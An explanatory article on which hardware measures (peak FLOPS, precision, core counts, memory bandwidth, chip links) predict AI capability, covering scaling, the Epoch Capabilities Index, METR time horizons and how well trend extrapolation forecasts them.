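# Which Hardware Measures Predict AI Capability, and How Well Trend Extrapolation Forecasts Them

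## How a hardware-based forecast of AI works

A hardware-based forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) extends a trend in computer hardware into the future to estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability. The trend may be the speed of a chip, the price of a calculation, or the total amount of calculation that goes into one AI model. Forecasters use hardware because its records are fairly regular and much longer than comparable records of what AI models can do. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors on which developers train most AI models, doubled their speed at one standard kind of arithmetic about every 2.3 years for nearly two decades, according to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) by the research group Epoch AI.

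A forecaster needs a series of steps to link chip speed to AI capability, because a faster chip does not by itself make a more capable machine.

### From chip to capability

A hardware-based forecast starts with price-performance, the number of arithmetic operations per second that a dollar buys. Multiplying this by a developer's spending on chips gives the combined speed of those chips. Multiplying that speed by the length of the training run, the period in which a model's internal numbers are adjusted to fit its data, gives the training compute, the total number of operations the run uses.

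Suppose a developer spends $300 million on 10,000 chips at $30,000 each. Each chip's peak speed, the maximum stated by its maker, is 10^15 operations per second. Chips run below their peak in practice (Epoch AI gives a range of 20% to 70% for AI training), so assume they average 40% of it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The training compute is then 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million, or about 3.5 × 10^25 operations.

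Forecasters also account for better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the operations, each operation does the work of three under the old method. They multiply training compute by this gain and call the product effective compute, which lets them compare models from different years. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays from about 2021, treats price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency as factors that multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles effective compute.

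More effective compute lowers a model's pretraining loss. Pretraining is when a model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If a model gives a probability of one half to the word that comes next, its loss on that word is one bit; if it gives a probability of one eighth, the loss is three bits. Researchers have fitted curves, called scaling laws, that relate loss to compute.

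The last step, from loss to scores on tests of ability, is the least precise. A lower loss means a model predicts text better, but nobody can calculate from the loss alone whether it can fix a faulty program. Forecasters therefore compare past scores with past compute and look for a pattern.

Models can also gain ability in ways outside this chain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In the same few months, developers were spending more compute on answering questions and relying more on reinforcement learning after pretraining, which rewards a model for correct results. A forecaster who counts only pretraining operations will miss such gains.

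### Units and growth rates

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. It is usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store most fractional numbers, and FLOP/s means operations per second. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, which is 32 in the FP32 format and 16 in FP16. Shorter numbers take up less space on the chip and move faster. Epoch AI found that, on average, the same chip ran about 8 times faster in FP16 than in FP32, and about 13 times faster with 8-bit whole numbers. Part of the gain came from special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, which chipmakers added along with the shorter formats. Epoch AI equates the speed-ups from lower precision with three to nine years of ordinary progress in FP32, so if a data series changes precision partway through, the resulting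 jump should not be extrapolated as part of the trend.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. A chip that can multiply numbers faster than its memory can supply them is idle part of the time.

Some authors calculate price-performance by dividing a chip's speed by its purchase price. In the example above, that gives 10^15 / 30,000, or about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Epoch AI instead divides the number of operations the chip could perform in two years of use by its price, which gives about 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar for the same chip. The two measures grow at the same rate as long as the assumed working life stays fixed. Both usually leave out the costs of electricity, cooling and staff.

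Doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. If it grows by a fraction g each year, it has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^T after T years. Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for T gives:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Epoch AI measured chip speed growing 35% a year, so g is 0.35 and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.300, or 2.3 years. Dividing 100% by 35% would give 2.9 years, which is too long because growth compounds.

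Charts of such series normally use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, which a forecaster can extend, and a change in the growth rate appears as a bend. On an ordinary scale, the early years would lie flat along the bottom of the chart.

Logarithms also turn the multiplications in the chain into additions, so each link's contribution is easy to see. Suppose, for illustration, that price-performance grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, spending by 2 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 8.1 a year and doubles every four months. The logarithms (to base 10) of the three factors are 0.13, 0.30 and 0.48, so chips account for about a seventh of the total. In Epoch AI's account of the decade to 2023, faster chips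 also played a modest part, and most of the progress came from using more compute.

### Two measures of capability

For the last step in the chain, a forecaster needs a measure of AI ability that stays usable for many years. Single benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, do not last that long. Epoch AI estimates that they tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top.

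The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index counts 41 of them. Many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, and from the overlaps a statistical model can estimate which benchmarks are harder, much as an examination board compares pupils who sat different papers. The formula appears in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

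expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The machine-learning test WeirdML and the puzzle test ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. Increasing ECI from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

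Epoch AI set the ECI scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, and every other score is relative to those two. According to Epoch AI, a ten-point gain is in theory equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI fits the index using only benchmark results and assumes nothing about compute or release dates, so if ECI rises with compute, the fitting method did not build in that relation.

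The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and a model with a high score does not necessarily do ordinary work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

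METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses ability in units of human working time. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One three-second task is to pick out which of four files is a shell script; one that takes a person 56 minutes is to write a program that converts data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. Professionals made over 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The researchers then gave each AI model, equipped with software tools, about eight tries at every task and fitted this curve:

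probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that ECI uses, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. It grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days.

A time horizon describes how hard a task is rather than how much time a model needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that AI models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results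 on the rest. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons are four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%. The kind of work matters even more. METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

The growth rate of time horizons is less uncertain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the times humans need for the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal ratios in task length may also not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228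 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A straight line fitted to the whole record averages over these easy and hard stretches.

The measure has become imprecise at the top of its range. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, but long tasks remained scarce, and by May it was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR released an update in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update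 adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one new task, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful.

### Three meanings of "predicts"

People who say that a hardware measure predicts AI capability may mean any of three things. The weakest is that the measure and capability rise together. This is easy to satisfy, because almost any two things that grow steadily will correlate. Cinema ticket prices, for example, have risen along with chip speed.

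A stronger claim is that one series helps to forecast the other on data the forecaster has not seen. This can be true even if the first does not cause the second. For example, sales of cooling equipment for data centres might forecast next year's AI models well, because developers order the cooling before they train, but doubling those sales would not improve the models.

The strongest claim is causal, meaning that changing one quantity changes the other. Researchers can test it by training the same model design several times with different amounts of compute and keeping everything else the same. A government that restricts chip exports relies on this claim, but someone who only wants to predict when AI will gain an ability does not need it. A cause can also be a poor predictor. Better algorithms improve models, but if breakthroughs arrive irregularly, past ones are little help in predicting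 the date of the next.

The forecasting claim can be checked with an out-of-sample test, or hindcast. The tester hides the later part of a record, fits a method to the earlier part only, and compares its forecasts with the hidden data. Suppose a chip's speed, in arbitrary units, was 10, 20, 40 and 80 in years 1 to 4. One forecaster extends the yearly doubling, and another adds the average yearly rise, about 23 units, to the latest value. The tester then compares both forecasts with the hidden speeds for years 5 and 6.

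| Year | Actual speed | Forecast from yearly doubling | Forecast from a fixed yearly rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 160 | 103 |
| 6 | 150 | 320 | 127 |

The doubling rule fitted the first four years exactly, but by year 6 its forecast is more than twice the actual speed. The fixed rise fitted the early years badly, but its forecasts are off by a factor of only about 1.2 in both later years. A close fit to past data is therefore a poor guide to forecast accuracy. This example is weak evidence because it uses one series and one cut-off, and the doubling rule would have forecast better if growth had held for two more years. In their study of acceleration, Epoch AI's researchers moved the cut-off forward one observation at a time, refitted eight candidate curves at each step and scored them mainly on the following six months.

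Knowledge of later years can bias even a careful hindcast. The tester may have chosen the method because it fits a record whose ending is already known. The data may also reflect later results, since Epoch AI refits ECI to all its results together, and a new benchmark can slightly change the scores of old models. A forecast published in advance avoids both problems. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

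## Core counts, clock speed and peak operations per second

A chip's peak speed is the product of three factors:

peak speed = cores × operations per core per cycle × clock speed

A core is a unit of the chip that does arithmetic. The clock speed is the number of cycles the chip runs per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second. The P100, a GPU that NVIDIA released in 2016, has 3,584 cores. In one cycle each core can multiply two FP32 numbers and add a third, which counts as two operations. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator* lists a top clock speed of 1.48 GHz. The peak is therefore 3,584 × 2 × 1.48 billion = 10.6 trillion operations per second, or 10.6 teraFLOPS (TFLOPS), which matches the peak in NVIDIA's data sheet. In FP16 each core does four operations per cycle, so the peak doubles to 21.2 TFLOPS.

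The three factors have grown at very different times and for different reasons.

### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years, and "Moore's law" usually means this later version. It describes the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits, not how fast the chip calculates. But many people use the name for a doubling of performance, as NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* does, because for decades more transistors reliably brought more speed.

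Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in a 1974 paper. Suppose a chipmaker shrinks every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its old size and lowers the voltage in the same proportion. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. It also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times faster. The power it uses follows this rule:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

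When a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrink to 0.7 of their old values, its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, also falls to 0.7, and its clock speed can rise 1.4 times. Its power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times clock speed, so it falls by about half. The transistor's area also halves, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre than before. Under this pattern, known as Dennard scaling, chipmakers could double the transistors on a chip of the same size and run them 1.4 times faster without using more power. Intel's desktop processors went from 100 MHz in 1994 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, a 38-fold rise.

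Dennard scaling broke down in the mid-2000s because chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor turns on above a threshold voltage, and the lower that threshold is, the more current leaks through the transistor when it is off. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor unchanged (0.7 × 1 × 1.4) but halves its area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. Chips were already producing nearly as much heat as cooling could remove, so makers raised clock speeds only slowly after that. Intel's fastest desktop processor peaked at 3.8 GHz in 2004 and 6.2 GHz in 2024, only 1.6 times as high.

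Transistor counts kept rising, and chipmakers used the extra transistors to add cores. Intel and AMD began selling two-core desktop processors in 2005. GPUs already had many simple cores with slow clocks, which left room for both core counts and clock speeds to grow. By AnandTech's figures, NVIDIA's P100 had 1.24 times as many cores as its K40 of 2013 and 1.69 times the top clock speed. Clock speed thus contributed more than core count to GPU progress for a few years after clock speeds had stalled in desktop processors.

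### Why more cores need not mean more speed

More cores speed up a program only where they can share the work. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967. If a fraction p of a program's running time can be sped up by a factor s, the whole program speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core. Many cores can share 95 minutes of the work, but the other 5 minutes are steps that must run one after another. With 10 cores the program takes 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 minutes, so it runs 6.9 times faster. With 100 cores it takes 5.95 minutes (16.8 times faster), and with 1,000 cores about 5.1 minutes (19.6 times faster). Going from 100 to 1,000 cores saves only 51 seconds, and no number of cores can make the program more than 20 times faster.

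AI training largely avoids this limit because most of the work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, and a chip can calculate each entry of the answer separately. Developers also tend to train larger models when they get more chips. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, pointed out in 1988 that the speed-up is greater when the problem grows with the number of cores. If the shared part of the program above grows 100-fold while the 5-minute part stays the same, 100 cores still finish in 100 minutes, but a single core would need 9,505 minutes, so the speed-up is 95.

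### Why core counts fail for AI chips

Core counts are a fair way to compare chips only if their cores do the same amount of work per cycle at the same clock speed. NVIDIA's K80, released in 2014, had 4,992 cores, about 1,400 more than NVIDIA's P100, but because its clock was slower, it peaked at 8.74 TFLOPS in FP32, compared with 10.6 for the P100.

Chipmakers also use the word "core" for different things. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of Intel's "vector engines" does about the work of a whole group of NVIDIA's cores. A chip can also have more cores than its buyers can use. The silicon for NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, contains 18,432 general-purpose cores, but NVIDIA sells versions with 16,896 or 14,592, partly because manufacturing defects make some cores unusable.

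The H100 shows how misleading core counts have become. The table compares its fastest version with the P100. The transistor counts come from eTeknix's *Nvidia Details Tesla P100 Pascal GPU Specifications* and NVIDIA's white paper on the H100. The H100's FP16 speeds come from reference notes by Lockwood, a supercomputer engineer.

| | P100 (2016) | H100 (2022) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 80 billion | 5.2× |
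| General-purpose cores | 3,584 | 16,896 | 4.7× |
| Top clock speed of those cores | 1.48 GHz | 1.98 GHz | 1.3× |
| FP16 speed, general-purpose cores | 21.2 TFLOPS | 133.8 TFLOPS | 6.3× |
| FP16 speed, fastest units | 21.2 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 47× |

The number of cores grew by about the same factor as the number of transistors, while peak FP16 speed grew ten times as much. Cores and clock speed together account for a factor of 6.3 of the FP16 increase. The remaining factor of 7.4 comes from matrix units (circuits for multiplying matrices, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores).

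The 47-fold gain is measured with both chips using FP16, so none of it comes from lower precision. Using the 8-bit formats that the P100's successors introduced for AI increases the gain further. The H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOPS in these formats, about 93 times the P100's FP16 speed.

NVIDIA's final data sheet also lists 1,979 TFLOPS for FP16, but an asterisk marks this as the speed with sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip multiplications by zero. Sparsity doubles the speed only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Half of 1,979 is about 989, in line with Lockwood's figure and close to the 1,000 that NVIDIA estimated in its white paper before the chip shipped. Someone who missed the asterisk would put the FP16 gain over the P100 at 93-fold instead of 47-fold.

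Matrix units are faster mainly because they waste less energy. According to *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, a chip uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode any instruction and fetch the numbers it needs. An FP16 multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so a general-purpose core uses 20 times as much energy on the preparation as on the arithmetic. A matrix instruction needs the same preparation but starts a large batch of multiply-adds that take 110 picojoules, so the preparation uses only about a quarter as much energy as the arithmetic. Each of NVIDIA's first matrix units, introduced in the V100 in 2017, did 64 multiply-adds per cycle, or 128 operations, compared with four for a general-purpose core in FP16.

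Counting matrix units instead of cores does not solve the problem. According to NVIDIA's *Tesla V100* (2017), that chip had 640 matrix units and a peak speed of 120 TFLOPS. The H100 has only 528 but is eight times faster, because each unit handles larger matrices. In its white paper, NVIDIA attributes the sixfold gain in peak speed between the A100 of 2020 and the H100 to four factors. Each matrix unit does twice as much per cycle, the 8-bit format doubles speed again, the clock is about 1.3 times faster, and the increase in the number of units contributes a factor of only 1.22.

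A measure of total speed can also mislead if it leaves out the matrix units, which AI developers mostly use. In Epoch AI's data, the general-purpose cores of NVIDIA's L40 reach 91 TFLOPS in FP32, compared with 67 for the H100, but the H100's matrix units are more than five times faster than the L40's in FP16.

Amdahl's law applies to matrix units too, since they speed up only matrix arithmetic. If matrix arithmetic takes 90% of a program's time on general-purpose cores, and matrix units do that part 7.4 times faster, the whole program runs 4.5 times faster. Peak speed therefore overstates the gain for any program that does much besides matrix arithmetic.

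### Estimates of growth in peak speed

Del Sozzo and colleagues, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected data on 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They took peak speeds mainly from NVIDIA's own documents and fitted this curve by regression:

speed = α × e^(βt)

The variable t is the year, and α and β are constants. The yearly growth rate is e^β − 1. For each chip, the team used the speed of the fastest unit available at a given precision, so matrix units replaced general-purpose cores in the series as soon as NVIDIA introduced them. NVIDIA's chips had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the team used FP32 speed for those chips, which processed 16-bit numbers in FP32.

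FP16 speed grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, and FP32 speed grew 51% a year, doubling every 1.67 years. Memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.4 years. If only the fastest chip of each year is counted, FP16 speed grew 69% a year, slightly slower than Intel's desktop processors improved in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still held. GPU makers nearly matched that pace without Dennard scaling, but had to use more power. NVIDIA's top chip was rated at 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025.

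Epoch AI's estimates are much lower, and those based on Huang's law, which NVIDIA promotes, are much higher.

| Estimate | Chips | What counts as speed | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | Fastest unit on each chip | 62% | 1.43 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 | The same | The same | 51% | 1.67 years |
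| Epoch AI, FP16 | AI chips from many makers | Matrix units mostly in a separate series | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Huang's law, 2024 version | Five NVIDIA chips, 2016–2024 | Fastest format on each chip, from 16 bits down to 4 | 138% | 0.8 years |

Part of the gap between the MIT and Epoch AI figures comes from the choice of chips. Epoch AI counts any GPU or similar processor that developers used to train a notable AI model, or that large cloud companies rent out for machine learning. Its list of more than 180 chips therefore includes gaming cards, Google's processors and chips from Chinese makers such as Baidu. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to chips few people use. Their regression has a similar weakness, because it gives each chip model equal weight regardless of how many NVIDIA sold.

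The treatment of matrix units probably matters more. Epoch AI's FP16 series lists the H100 at about 130 TFLOPS, the speed of its general-purpose cores, and puts the 990 TFLOPS of its matrix units in another series. But some recent chips, including NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, appear in both series with the same speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for a single series because the two kinds of circuit share limited space on the chip. NVIDIA, for example, has cut back its circuits for FP64, the 64-bit format that scientists use, while adding matrix units.

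The MIT method describes the past better, because AI training runs on the fastest units, but extending its rate into the future is riskier. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP16 circuits and matrix units, which arrived in 2016 and 2017, raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. Fitting a single curve spreads that jump over the whole period. Growth of 62% a year for 18 years multiplies speed by about 6,100. Removing a one-off factor of ten leaves about 610, which is 43% a year, or a doubling time of 1.9 years. This rough calculation closes most of the gap with Epoch AI's estimate. A forecaster who uses the 1.43-year doubling time is assuming that jumps of this size will keep arriving.

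Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which is close to the MIT rate. That period starts just before the jump, and the overview lists lower precision as one of the main sources of progress.

### Huang's law and the limits of lower precision

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, first spoke of a "new law" in a 2018 keynote, according to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. He said that GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, compared with tenfold under Moore's law. The tenfold figure was generous to Moore's law, since doubling every two years gives less than sixfold in five years. Others soon named the claim Huang's law.

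Dally's 2023 talk gave a fuller version, in which the speed of a single NVIDIA chip had risen 1,000-fold in about ten years. Dally split the gain into four factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits to 8 | 16 |
| Complex instructions, such as those for matrix units | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing, from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre processes | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

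The factors multiply to a 1,000-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, shorter number formats supplied 40% of it and better manufacturing only 13%. The balance was nearly the reverse during the years of Dennard scaling, when smaller transistors also brought faster clocks.

In 2024 NVIDIA presented another version, with a 1,000-fold gain in eight years. It ran from the P100's 19 TFLOPS in FP16 (for a slightly slower model than the one in the table above) to the Blackwell B200's 20,000 TFLOPS in a 4-bit format with sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise it for using only five chips and for mixing precisions. A 4-bit operation is less useful than a 16-bit one because its numbers are much coarser. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for about a factor of four, and sparsity for another two. Without these two factors the gain is about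 125-fold, or 83% a year. That is still faster than the MIT rate, partly because the period begins with the last NVIDIA flagship without matrix units and so includes the whole jump from adding them.

Shorter number formats raise peak operations per second because numbers with fewer bits need smaller circuits. In Dally's figures, an FP32 multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and an FP16 multiplier takes up 1,640, less than a quarter of the area. Whole chips usually gain less than the multipliers do, because halving the number of bits only halves the amount of data to store and move.

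These gains must run out because a number cannot have less than one bit. A 16-bit format can represent at most 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256, a 4-bit format 16 and a 1-bit format two. The most common formats for AI now have 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. Even if developers could train and run models with single-bit numbers, going from four bits to one would yield about a fourfold gain in speed, which is less than three years of progress at the MIT rate for FP16.

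Better number formats can still reduce rounding error without using more bits. Dally showed that rounding a number to the nearest 4-bit integer can produce an error of up to 33%, while a 4-bit format with logarithmic spacing limits the error to 9%. This makes short formats usable for more kinds of work, but it does not halve the number of bits again.

Peak speed can still grow quickly at a fixed number of bits. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reported 50,000 TFLOPS for Rubin in a 4-bit format, five times the peak of its predecessor, Blackwell. Part of the growth in recent chips comes from using more silicon. The H100's die, the single piece of silicon that holds its circuits, is already close to the largest that chipmaking machines can print at once. Since Blackwell, NVIDIA has joined multiple dies into one GPU, which raises the speed of each GPU without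 raising the speed per square millimetre.

Epoch AI found that new number formats took three to four years to come into wide use in past cycles. A hardware series can therefore include a chip's speed in its newest format years before most developers train models at that precision.

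## Memory bandwidth and the links between chips

A chip can calculate only with numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. An AI model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, far more than fits beside those units. They therefore sit in separate memory chips and move to the units for each calculation. The share of time a chip spends waiting for data depends on the task.

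### The roofline model

In 2009 Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson, computer scientists in Berkeley, published a simple way to estimate this loss, the roofline model:

achievable speed = min(peak speed, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of operations a program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. The formula's graph of achievable speed against operations per byte slopes upward until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then runs flat, like a roof.

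NVIDIA's H100 has an FP16 peak of 989 TFLOPS and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes (TB) per second, a ratio of 295 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations than that for each byte it moves to or from memory cannot reach the peak. At 10 operations per byte, for example, it reaches at most 33.5 TFLOPS, or 3% of the peak.

Text generation does few operations per byte read from memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to use every parameter to choose each token. If a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, the chip must read 70 gigabytes (GB) per token. The H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so a single user gets at most about 48 tokens a second. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations per byte, so generating 48 tokens a second takes only 6.7 TFLOPS. That is 0.3%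 of the H100's 8-bit peak of 1,979 TFLOPS. Doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the time a user waits for an answer, while doubling the peak would not shorten it.

### Serving many users at once

Companies that run AI models avoid most of this waste by batching, or processing many users' requests together. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to generate one token for every user in the batch. With 30 users, it does 60 operations per byte of parameters instead of two.

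Each user also adds data to move. A model stores intermediate results for every earlier token of a conversation to avoid recalculating them, and it reads them back for each new token. In a model built like Meta's Llama 3 70B, this cache holds 163,840 numbers per token. At one byte each, a conversation of 2,000 tokens takes up 0.33 GB. The H100 has 80 GB of memory and the parameters fill 70 GB, so about 30 such conversations fit in the rest. To generate one token for each conversation, the chip reads about 80 GB. It can do this 42 times a second, which produces 1,260 tokens. That is 26 times its output with one user, and each user loses only 12% in speed. Even so, the chip uses about 9% of its peak 8-bit computing speed.

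In larger systems the trade-off is steeper. In November 2026 MLCommons, an industry group that runs standard speed tests, published results for NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the system produced 48,929 tokens a second with 1,536 requests running at once, but only 31.9 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second and 160.9 for each user. One user in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token with 1,536 requests, compared with 0.2 seconds with five. Any reported speed for a chip's text generation therefore needs to include the batch size.

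Batching helps less with AI agents, which carry a long history through their tasks. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis built a test from recorded sessions of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Its *AgentX v1.0 methodology* reports that the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. With the Llama-like design above, the cache for that request would take up 23 GB, and the chip would have to read all of it for every new token. An H100 could then generate no more than about 144 tokens a second in total, even with unlimited memory capacity and any number of users. Many newer models have smaller caches, which raises this ceiling.

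Agents also need less arithmetic than the length of their input suggests. When a model reads a prompt, it uses each parameter for thousands of tokens at once, so the chip's peak arithmetic speed is usually the limit. But an agent resends nearly the same history with each request, and the system can reuse the cache from earlier requests. In SemiAnalysis's illustration, the twentieth request of a session takes 234,900 tokens from the cache and has only 1,600 new ones to process. The remaining work is mostly moving data in and out of memory. SemiAnalysis notes that the cache for a long session can exceed a chip's fast memory, so operators have to move part of it to slower storage and fetch it back efficiently.

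The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius measured how much this matters by running 512 coding sessions at a time on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips, for eight hours per set-up. Nexithon Technologies reports that adding shared flash storage for the cache raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, the chips spent 60% of their prompt-reading work reprocessing history. WEKA has an interest in the result, and the size of the gain may be specific to this workload, but both set-ups used the same chips with the same peak speed.

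### Why training depends more on operations and links

In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together and spends most of its time multiplying large matrices. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on only 3n² numbers, including the result. In FP16, which uses two bytes per number, that is n/3 operations per byte if each number moves once. For n = 4,096, this is 1,365 operations per byte, well above the H100's break-even point of 295, so peak speed is the limit.

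Large training runs have a different bottleneck, the links between chips. Google trained its PaLM model on 6,144 chips. In the simplest arrangement, each chip processes its own share of the text and calculates how every parameter should change. The chips then add up their results over these links before starting the next step. Epoch AI lists NVLink, NVIDIA's link between H100s, at 900 GB per second, and PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a computer, at 128 GB per second.

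For a model with 70 billion parameters, one set of weight updates in FP16 is 140 GB. Sending it once takes 0.16 seconds over NVLink and 1.1 seconds over PCIe. If the chips calculate for one second and then wait for the transfer, they are busy 86% of the time with NVLink and 48% with PCIe. Engineers reduce the wait by sending data while the chips calculate, but a very slow link will still leave a fast chip idle part of the time.

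PCIe speed grew only fourfold between 2011 and 2023, about 12% a year, which is one reason NVIDIA and Google designed their own links. Eight H100s in one server exchange data at full NVLink speed, but data for more distant servers has to cross slower networks.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts at a problem before the developer updates its parameters, and this writing has the same memory limits as any other text generation. A developer who relies more on reinforcement learning therefore needs more memory bandwidth for training too.

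### The memory wall

The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee popularised the term "memory wall" in a 1995 paper. They argued that processors were improving so much faster than memory that waiting for data would eventually determine the speed of most programs.

AI chips show the same divergence. Across NVIDIA's datacentre chips, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew about 23% a year, while FP16 speed grew 62%. For the best chip of each year, the rates were 30% and 69%. In 2016, NVIDIA's P100 could do about 29 FP16 operations in the time it took to move one byte from memory, and by 2022 the H100 could do 295. Matrix units account for most of this tenfold rise, because they made the arithmetic 7.4 times faster without increasing memory bandwidth.

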